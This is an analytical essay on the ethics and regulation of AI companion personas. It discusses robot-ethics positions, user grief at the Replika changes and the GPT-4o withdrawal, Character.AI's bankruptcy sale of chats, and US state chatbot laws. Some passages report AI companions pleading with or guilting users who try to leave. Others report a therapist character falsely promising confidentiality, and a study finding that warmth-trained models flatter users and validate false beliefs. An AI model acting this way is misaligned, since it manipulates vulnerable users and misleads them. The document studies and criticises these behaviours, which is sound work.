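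First-year students have many other people to talk to, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Such reports can't show what would have happened without the app, but even if only some of them are correct, the benefit is enormous. However, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The correlation could also arise if people turn to AI because they already see less of others.

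Brief relief suits a subscription company because users who feel better for an evening have a reason to return the next day. That isn't sinister in itself, since people also return daily to cafés, but a company that profits from these visits has little incentive to help users find lasting companionship elsewhere. De Freitas and colleagues later used a companion with the same name, Jessie, in their experiments on manipulative farewells. Changing only the reply to "goodbye" was enough to make a companion that had eased people's loneliness serve a company's interests against theirs.

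### Positions in robot ethics

Philosophers debated artificial companions long before language models could talk like friends. Responding to the success of Sony's robot dog AIBO, Sparrow argues in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only by deluding themselves, perhaps unconsciously, that it is a real animal. In his view, this delusion violates a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and manufacturers act unethically insofar as they presuppose or encourage it. The objection applies even if the manufacturer only wants the owner to be happy.

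Rodogno argues in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* that affection for robot pets need not involve the sentimentality that Sparrow condemns. Sparrow's premise also looks too strong in light of the PARO trial. Residents' moods were much the same with a disabled seal as with a working one, and people can enjoy holding a soft toy without believing it is alive. The premise fits best when a person can't correct the mistake, as with someone in advanced dementia who thinks PARO is hungry.

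Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In the hands of machines* that even if robots could do some of the work in care homes, economic pressure would probably lead the homes to reduce the human contact that residents need. They consider it unethical to substitute robots for real social interaction, and propose that older people take part in deliberations about using robots in their care. On this view, a care home can't show that residents share a goal just by saying that they do.

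In *Granny and the robots*, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey share the concern about human contact. They also worry that older people could feel like objects, lose privacy and liberty, or be deceived or infantilised, and they ask when older people should be allowed to control a robot. They weigh these dangers against the benefits and do not reject care robots altogether.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whether or not the deceiver benefits. A care home could therefore wrong its residents with a robot it bought for their sake. In their view, a robot deceives people if it creates the illusion that it has a mind. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom they criticise, count a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into taking it for a real human or animal, so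 a companion that admits it is an AI would not be deceiving its user when it says it missed them.

In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2012), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues that people bond even with simple robots, which can feel nothing in return. A company could exploit such a bond to get owners to buy its products. Guilt or empathy might stop a person from taking advantage of a friend in this way, but the robot has neither.

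A group of British researchers reached a similar view in 2010, when they drafted principles of robotics at a meeting organised by two UK research councils. One principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that robots are machines. In their commentary, the researchers welcome robot toys that comfort people who can't keep a pet, but object to a manufacturer waiting until owners are attached and then claiming that the toy has needs, to get them to spend more. The principle therefore allows a robot seal to comfort its owner, but does not allow a persona to plead with a user who is trying to cancel.

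Kate Darling, a researcher in human-robot interaction, argues that whether such bonds are desirable depends on the robot's function. In *Who's Johnny?* (2017), she writes that encouraging people to see a robot as lifelike is undesirable when it interferes with the robot's use, as it might for a military robot, but can be desirable when the robot's work is social, as in therapy or education. Her argument supports a friendly character for a therapy chatbot more readily than for a bomb-disposal robot, but a company can also call its product "social" because users' affection increases sales.

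The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He argues that people can't see into their human friends' minds and have to judge them by how they behave, so a robot that consistently behaved like a friend could be one. That consistency is hard to guarantee in a commercial companion, because the company can change the companion's behaviour overnight. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher argues that a robot betrays its owner if it conceals something it can do, such as recording them, but not if it only appears to have feelings it lacks. By this standard, a virtual interviewer's "I'm sorry to hear that" is fairly innocent, but the interviewer would betray soldiers if it secretly passed their answers to their commanders.

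### Whether a shared goal is enough

The case for relying on shared goals is strongest when something serious is at stake. If a friendly chatbot gets a depressed man through exercises he had been avoiding, he gets what he wanted, and the objection that no one felt the approval it expressed seems minor. Anyone who would withhold the friendly version needs to explain how staying depressed would be better for him.

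Sharing someone's goal does not justify every way of achieving it. Suppose a doctor shows a smoker another patient's scan and tells him the tumour is his own. They both want him to quit, and the fright works. The doctor has still wronged him, and he may sell his house or say goodbye to his children because of her lie. Their shared goal means that she wasn't using him for someone else's benefit, but it doesn't excuse the lie. Likewise, a patient's wish to recover is not enough to justify an AI coach pretending to be hurt when the patient misses a pill.

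A good end doesn't justify an objectionable means that isn't needed to achieve it, so a deployer that appeals to a shared goal should be able to show that a plainer design would work less well. In the PARO trial, which made this comparison, the robot seal did about as well for mood with its robotic features turned off. Virtual interviewers and therapy chatbots should be tested the same way. Warmer designs do better at relieving loneliness, at least for an evening, but loneliness is also where a subscription company has the most to lose if users stop needing its product.

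A persona may be able to be warm without pretending to have feelings. People felt less lonely after talking to Jessie largely because they felt heard, and a chatbot can ask good questions, remember the answers and respond to what someone said without claiming to have missed them. An experiment could compare such a chatbot with one that also professes affection. If both reduced loneliness equally, the professions of affection would add nothing to users' wellbeing, and a company would need another reason to keep them.

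Deployers also need to plan for a time when they no longer share their users' goals. If a clinic sells its app to an advertising company, the buyer also acquires the patients' attachment to the persona, which they formed while the clinic was trying to make them well. The sale contract could require the buyer to retire the persona, or at least to tell patients plainly who now runs it and how the new owner makes money.

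## Side effects a deployer can foresee

Attachment to AI personas leads to several harms that deployers don't want but that a careful deployer would expect. A clinic that sells its app to an advertising company probably never wanted to hurt its patients, but it could have predicted that the sale would hurt some of them.

### Intended and foreseen harm

Philosophers have long distinguished harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. In a standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to break an enemy's morale. Another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians who live nearby. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the pilot who bombs the factory may be justified if destroying it matters enough, while the other pilot is not. One way to tell the two kinds of harm apart is to ask whether each plan would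 still work if the civilians survived. The plan to break morale would fail, but the plan to destroy the factory would still succeed.

The same test works for personas. When a companion pleads with a user who is trying to cancel, the plea works by making it unpleasant to leave. It would fail if the user felt nothing, so the company intends the discomfort. A company that closes an app doesn't need its users to grieve, so their grief is a side effect.

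Engineered attachment blurs the line between intended effects and foreseeable side effects, because distress at separation is one of the markers of attachment. A company that keeps subscribers because leaving would hurt relies on their capacity for that distress. If it later shuts the app down, it no longer wants anyone to feel the distress, but it could have foreseen that some users would.

Calling a harm a side effect does not excuse it. Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a pilot who doesn't want to kill civilians must also try to reduce the number of civilian deaths, even at some risk to himself. T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), doubts that intentions usually determine whether an act is permissible. On either view, a deployer has to justify the harm it foresees, and Walzer's condition would also require it to accept some loss to reduce that harm.

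It is reasonable to hold a deployer responsible for a side effect if similar harm had happened before, the side effect was likely to reach some users, and the deployer knew or could have known about it in time to act.

A deployer with many users can foresee that a persona will harm some of them, even without knowing which ones. If each user independently has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that at least one of n users is harmed is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, a clinic with 100 patients has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one case. A company with a million users is almost certain to see at least one, and should expect about 100.

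In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Nobody can reliably price grief, but the rule is still useful when a precaution is cheap. Warning users a month before a major change costs a company little, so even a modest risk of serious distress is reason enough to do it.

### Grief when a persona changes or ends

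Companies have had good evidence of this harm since February 2023, when Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. The companions kept their names and faces but now rejected users who tried to be intimate. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

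De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, studied users' reactions to the update and then ran experiments on similar losses. Many users felt that the update had replaced their companion with somebody else. Those who felt this way were more likely to mourn and to think less of the new version than of the original. A company can therefore end a persona in its users' eyes without shutting anything down. An engineer who tests an update for errors and offensive replies might not notice this effect.

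Luka may have had good reasons for the change, especially if children were using the app, but it could have protected them without surprising adults who had paid for the feature.

Soulmate, another companion app, closed altogether in September 2023. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected accounts from 58 volunteers who had used it. Their reactions ranged from indifference to the kind of grief that follows a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another app. The sample can't establish how common each reaction was, but the accounts show that users of the same app can experience its closure very differently. A deployer therefore can't assume that everyone is coping because most users seem calm.

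OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is evidence that users can also become attached to a general-purpose assistant. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though many people found the older model warmer. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people.

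*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 social media posts from the protest against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, while others had bonded with it as a companion. Lai concludes that the lack of choice was a key reason individual complaints grew into a campaign for users' rights. The posts come from people who cared enough to join a protest, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's other users. But if Lai is right, part of the harm came from how OpenAI withdrew the model, which it could easily have changed.

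Altman's admission suggests that OpenAI did not foresee the reaction. It could have foreseen it, because Replika's users had already been through something similar and Banks had published her study. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. They had kept choosing the model for six months after its replacement arrived, so they probably included many of the people most attached to it.

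### Character.AI's bankruptcy

When a deployer runs out of money, users may lose the persona and control of what they told it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running and would otherwise wind it down. In the meantime, users could delete their accounts or export their data.

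Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing cited in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). But it was losing $8–9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and several families had sued it over suicides and other harm to users. A start-up with losses like these can foresee that it may not stay in business to keep its characters running.

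On 2 December the company named the winners of an auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models for over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash. Disney won a $20 million licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. The licence does not cover the app or users' chats.

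Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's backer confidential. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge refused. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Both deals still need approval from the Delaware bankruptcy court, which had not ruled by 5 December and is due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

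#### What the characters promised

Users had reason to think their conversations were private, because the characters told them so. In the court filing that Smalley cites, a chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character posing as a therapist that told testers from two consumer groups their secrets would stay "just between you and me".

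Character.AI's privacy policy, however, allowed the transfer of personal information if the company was sold. The company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted to know what Character.AI had told users in earlier versions.

The company probably didn't write the therapist character's promise of confidentiality. Therapists promise confidentiality, and a language model playing one will tend to do the same. That makes the promise easy to predict, and the company could have discovered it by asking its own characters whether they kept secrets.

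#### What the buyer would get

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that in November the company put up for sale private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses, location-related data, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The buyer would also receive the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*.

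The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the court had already ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was still $10 million, offered little reassurance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and children would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitment about privacy or safety after that. The court can still add its own conditions.

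Character.AI replies that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says that the conversations are moving with the platform so that users can keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. The reply has some force, because a companion that has forgotten three years of conversations may no longer seem like the same companion. A court that kept all the chats from the buyer would protect users' privacy but also cause the kind of loss that Replika's users suffered.

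The exclusion of minors is incomplete because the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to children, and children often lie about their age. Someone who confided in a character at 16 may now be 19 and have an adult's account. The attorneys general want protection for chats that users wrote as minors, but the company did not mention those chats in its announcement.

Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting the chats would not necessarily remove what the models had learned from them. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission has made other companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. In 2022, for example, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built on information collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme. Jones wants the court to pause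 the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models.

#### Attachment as an asset

The cash price equals about three months of the platform's recent losses, which come to roughly $100 million a year, or $8–9 per monthly user. A new owner will therefore have to cut costs, earn more from users, or both. It may not need to make up the full amount, because the old company's losses presumably included legal bills that the buyer would not inherit, and because Disney has said it will hire most of the staff.

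An owner under that pressure would have acquired a large group of people who would rather pay than lose a character, along with a record of what they fear, want and regret. Together, these would let the company know both that a user is lonely on Sundays and which character could most easily sell her something. No evidence has emerged that Octave Advisors plans to do this. But unless the court writes protections into the sale, users can rely only on the new owner's good intentions.

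Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. That would be fairer than transferring the chats without asking, but users who refused could lose the character. Many attached users would agree for that reason alone, so the company would be getting their consent through the attachment it had encouraged.

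### Friendlier models make more mistakes

Warmth can also make a persona less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five language models on the new replies, then compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

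The warm versions were wrong more often on all four tasks. Warmth raised the probability of an incorrect answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. This was a substantial change, since the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

The gap between warm and original models widened from 6.8 points when users made no personal remark to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness along with their question. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. The warm models were more likely to agree with people, especially people who seemed upset.

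The researchers published the work in Nature in April 2026. In their summary, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that accuracy fell by "up to 30%" and that warm models were 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. The 30% figure is a maximum, so the averages from 2025 better indicate what a typical deployer might expect. In an example from Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models answer that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

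Further tests suggest that warmth itself is the cause. When the team trained two of the models on cold, concise replies instead, those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and refused harmful requests about as often as before, so they had not simply become worse overall. One plausible explanation is that people often soften the truth to keep a friend, and a model that learns to sound like a friend may learn to do the same.

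Instructing two of the models to be warm, instead of training them to be, also made them less reliable, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The study used models from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. It also doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, since a developer could train a model to be both warm and accurate, and reward it for correcting people kindly. But a deployer can't assume someone has done this. The usual benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because the warm models did well on them. A better test would be to take ordinary questions, add a sentence such as "I'm feeling really low today" and a mistaken guess at the answer, and count the model's errors.

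Users are unlikely to catch the mistakes, since participants in the UK trials found warm and cold versions of a model equally helpful. This is a concern for a health service designing a medication coach, because a patient may be upset about missing a pill and wrongly think she should take two the next day. When users expressed both distress and a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 12 points higher than the originals'.

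### Dependence among vulnerable users

A few users may come to depend on a persona in ways that damage the rest of their lives. The UK trials found early signs of this in participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less. The trials lasted four weeks, which was too short to show whether these participants came to harm. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people.

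These figures do not show that chatbots cause dependence. Lonely people may seek out companion chatbots, and some would be worse off without one. But whatever the cause, a deployer can know that its users include people who are easily hurt, because advertising a patient listener will attract people who have nobody to listen to them.

Commercial measures such as minutes of use and renewals tend to hide dependence, because a dependent user can look the same as a satisfied one. An average of two hours a day on Character.AI could mean that users were enjoying a hobby, as many people watch television for longer than that, or that a small number of them had stopped seeing their friends. To find out, a company has to ask users, for example by surveying the heaviest ones about their sleep, work and social lives.

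Character.AI's assets include risk scores attached to user accounts, so the company could identify particular users as being at risk, rather than knowing only that some of its millions of users were probably in danger. A deployer that has identified someone as being at risk has a much stronger duty to help. Keeping such scores is sensible, because a company can't protect people it hasn't noticed, but an owner with worse motives could use them to find people who would be easy to exploit.

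Vulnerable users are also exposed to the other side effects. Someone with few friends has more to lose when an AI companion disappears, and someone who is sad gets less accurate answers from a warm model. A deployer that averages each harm over all users could conclude that each one is small and overlook the users who suffer all of them.

Protecting these users can also harm them. In 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* describes this as part of an effort to make teenagers safer, but the change also took characters away from teenagers who had grown attached to them. The company first limited the chats to two hours a day, then reduced the limit over about a month before ending the chats, which was probably kinder than stopping overnight.

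### People miss anything they value

A company could fairly reply that people feel a loss when any product worth having goes away. Viewers grieve when a television series ends, regulars miss a pub that closes, and patients are sorry when a good doctor retires. Dogs usually die before their owners, yet hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to sell puppies. If the only way to avoid this harm is to make products nobody would miss, then avoiding it can't be an overriding aim.

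This reply rebuts the claim that it is wrong to offer a persona whose loss will foreseeably cause grief. Someone who had five good years with a companion and a bad month after losing it may well be glad of the whole experience. The reply is weaker as an excuse for how a deployer handles the ending. A company usually chooses when to replace a model and how much warning to give, whereas a breeder doesn't decide when a dog will die. The persona may also have told the user that it would always be there, which a dog can't do. And a company that shuts down may have records of users' conversations to sell, unlike a pub that closes.

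Replika users in the survey said they would mourn only the loss of a pet more than the loss of their companion. This makes pets an apt comparison and suggests a standard for deployers. People expect vets to tell owners what is coming, let them say goodbye and not try to sell them anything while they wait.

### Precautions before launch

These harms are easiest to limit before anyone has become attached. A deployer can start by using no more warmth than its goal requires. A medication coach may need very little, since there is only weak evidence that warmth makes people follow advice and fairly good evidence that it reduces accuracy. The coach could greet patients kindly and speak plainly about anything involving doses. The deployer of an AI companion has less room to reduce warmth because warmth is the product.

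A deployer can also plan the ending. Lange proposes advance notice and a temporary opt-out for updates, and both would help here too, as would a last conversation in which the persona does not beg. Some of Soulmate's users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, so it would help to let people export a description of the character as well as their chats. An army that issued a friendly robot would need a similar plan for replacing its software, and would also need to train crews not to spare the machine.

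A bankrupt company can't pay for a shutdown plan, so a start-up could set aside enough money at launch to run its service for a month or two after it stops taking payments. Some travel companies keep a similar reserve to bring stranded customers home. The reserve would make the companion slightly more expensive, which seems fair for a product whose failure can hurt people. Any notice period will have exceptions. If a persona starts encouraging users to harm themselves, the company should withdraw it the same day and focus on supporting the people who miss it.

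User data needs protection that survives a change of owner. A privacy policy offers limited protection because the company can revise it, as Character.AI did while looking for a buyer. In October 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.AI's user data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract the company offered bidders three weeks later contained none of them. By then the company needed a sale, and every restriction made the platform less attractive to buyers.

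Collecting less data is more reliable, because a court can't sell conversations that the company never kept. A companion could store its memories on the user's own phone, or keep a short summary and delete the full text after a few weeks. The company could also leave intimate conversations out of its training data, so that users can fully delete them. Each choice has drawbacks, such as losing the companion if the phone breaks or improving the model more slowly.

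A deployer that has to keep records can separate them from the business that might be sold. For example, a health service that hires a start-up to run its medication coach could hold the patients' conversations itself and give the start-up access only while the contract lasts. If the start-up failed, its creditors could sell the software and the coach's voice, but not the conversations.

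## Where law and company rules draw the line

American law requires few of these precautions. No federal law governs AI systems, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), so most of the rules come from the states. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026) compares the laws on companion chatbots that twelve states have passed. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

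### What the state laws forbid

All twelve laws require operators, the laws' usual word for deployers, to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm, and for referring them to help. All of these states except New York and Rhode Island also protect minors, generally by limiting sexual content, rewards for staying longer and emotional manipulation.

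The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, requires a notice that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking it was human. Almost everyone who talks to a chatbot knows what it is, so a companion app that calls itself an AI may never have to give adult users this notice. Its operator must still have a crisis protocol and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The act does not limit how a chatbot may try to keep adults or minors talking.

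A June 2025 draft of the California bill would have prohibited operators from using a chatbot to boost user engagement, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). After legislators dropped that provision, the bill dealt with notices and crises rather than the purpose of a persona.

In 2026, Oregon and Washington adopted limits on engagement that apply only to minors. Gluck (2026) compares them with California's law clause by clause in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from giving minors unpredictable rewards, simulating emotional dependence on them, or responding to a goodbye by expressing loneliness or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques", including excessive praise, romantic bonds, encouraging minors to keep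 things from their parents, and presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship.

The table adds two more laws, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| | California | Oregon | Washington | Connecticut | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to adults that it is an AI | If they would be misled | If they would think it human | Always, and every three hours | If they would think it human | If they would think it human |
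| Unpredictable rewards for minors | No rule | Barred | Not listed | Not listed | Barred if meant to increase engagement |
| Guilt or distress when a minor leaves | No rule | Barred | Barred | Barred if intended to extend the interaction | Barred, with any other output that discourages leaving |
| Telling minors to spend money to keep the relationship | No rule | Not listed | Barred | Barred if intended to extend the interaction | Not listed |
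| Can users sue under the act? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the state's consumer protection act | No | No |

Small differences in wording could matter a lot. In the experiments on manipulative farewells, teasers that played on people's curiosity held them longest. Hawaii's ban on outputs that discourage "disengagement" would cover this tactic, but Oregon's ban on arousing guilt or sympathy would not obviously do so. An operator in Oregon could therefore drop the pleas that users resent and keep using the teasers.

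Critics object that some of the terms are too vague to comply with. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for objective requirements that refer to concrete product features. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut's act does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence". Gluck expects some of Oregon's limits on what a chatbot may say to raise free speech questions. The vagueness objection is much stronger against a ban on fostering dependence than against a ban on making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which anyone can test for by sending a chatbot a few hundred farewells and reading the replies.

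None of the five laws prohibits a companion chatbot from begging an adult not to leave. Politics may be part of the reason. According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), the Trump administration wants a national framework for AI but asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children, so states run less risk of being overridden when they legislate about children than about anyone else. In testimony published in The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, a privacy campaigner asked Washington State to extend its ban on manipulative techniques to all users, because many adults are vulnerable too.

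For adults, the main protection is the crisis protocol. One pending case suggests that a referral alone may achieve little. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. His family's lawsuit alleges that Gemini had encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence. Google replied that "AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. If so, he received the kind of referral that the state laws require. The case supports the approach of Oregon and Connecticut, which require operators to do more when a user remains at risk after a referral, though a single case can't show how often referrals help.

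### Connecticut and foreseeable harm

The act that Connecticut's governor signed does not test whether an operator could foresee harm from a companion, although some lawyers have said it does. In May, the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) described a ban on offering a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance. Tobey and colleagues repeated the description in September. The wording probably comes from an earlier draft.

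Under the enacted text, an operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent self-harm, violence, disordered eating, romantic or sexual interaction, and discouraging a minor from seeking help from an adult. The measures must also prevent eight manipulative techniques that closely follow Washington's.

Neither version is a good test of foreseeable harm. Almost any language model could foreseeably produce a romantic sentence, and DLA Piper thought the wording it described might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. A workable test would consider how likely the harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent. The enacted version ties an operator's duty to what its competitors do. If every popular companion chatbot pleaded with teenagers who tried to leave, an operator could argue that its own measures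 were no worse than the industry's.

Connecticut also forbids the eight techniques only when they are "intended to extend interaction". Washington's law requires only that a technique cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. The difference matters when a model produces a plea that nobody at the company wrote or read. Connecticut's attorney general would have to show intent behind it, perhaps from records of how the company chose between versions of the model. Another clause may make this easier, because it forbids "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" the other prohibitions. A company that kept whichever version kept teenagers talking longest, without checking how it did so, could well be in breach.

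Another part of the act deals with changes to AI products, like those that left users of Replika grieving for their companions. Since October 2026, companies that sell AI subscriptions in Connecticut have had to tell customers beforehand whether they reserve the right to remove features or reduce their quality. They don't have to warn customers that they might grieve over such changes.

### Personas that escape the laws

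Tobey and colleagues note that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes. So many personas that deployers design to be likeable may fall outside the laws. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* describes a hypothetical hotel's virtual concierge that guests like so much that they keep talking to it and perhaps book a longer stay. The law firm warned that SB 243 might cover it. The hotel would presumably reply that it uses the concierge "only for customer service", which SB 243 exempts.

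Washington's law handles this case better because its business exemption does not cover a chatbot that sustains a relationship across several conversations and is likely to elicit emotional responses. A concierge chatbot that answers questions about breakfast stays exempt, but it loses the exemption if it remembers a guest's divorce and asks how she is coping. Connecticut's business exemption depends instead on whether the company markets the chatbot as a companion, so a company could keep the exemption by advertising carefully.

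It is unclear whether these laws would cover the health service's medication coach. Connecticut exempts systems that give medication reminders if they have no anthropomorphic features and are not designed to meet social or emotional needs. A coach that asks after a patient's grandchildren would probably not qualify, but the health service could try to claim the act's separate exemption for tools that deal with one discrete topic. Oregon exempts software that only supports patient care in a facility, regardless of how well it converses. Even if a law did cover the coach, adult patients would gain little beyond a notice and a crisis protocol.

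These laws would not help soldiers, such as a crew sending a robot towards a bomb, because Connecticut and Washington define a user as someone who uses a companion for personal purposes.

Hawaii has no business exemption, but this matters less than it seems to because its definition of a companion is narrow. A system counts only if its designers meant it to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An ordinary customer service bot does none of this, but the medication coach might do all three. Hawaii's rules therefore cover a persona designed to simulate a relationship, whatever business it serves, but they give adults almost no protection from it.

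### How companies have lobbied over scope

California's legislature passed two bills on AI companions in 2025. AB 1064 would have restricted minors' access to companions that did not meet certain safety criteria. *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that advocates largely backed it, while several industry groups preferred the more limited SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they would lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of AI.

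In the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The newspaper could not verify that figure, but it found that in 2025 Google spent more than $3 million lobbying in Sacramento and Meta spent nearly $5 million. Both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. These totals cover many bills, so they do not show how much the companies spent on this one or whether the lobbying changed the governor's mind. His objection was also reasonable, since DLA Piper later raised the same concern about Connecticut.

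In 2026 other states debated which chatbots the laws should cover. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded Google's and Meta's. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. NPR reports that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

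Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill, and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The group also argues that strict duties towards minors would push companies to verify everyone's age or collect more data about behaviour. That is a real drawback, particularly for users who confide in a chatbot because they think they are anonymous. But this argument concerns how to identify minors, and it does not justify exempting a chatbot because it is part of a larger product.

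The final Hawaii act has no such exemption, but a conference committee of the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) deleted the bill's definitions of "emotional attachment" and "emotional dependency".

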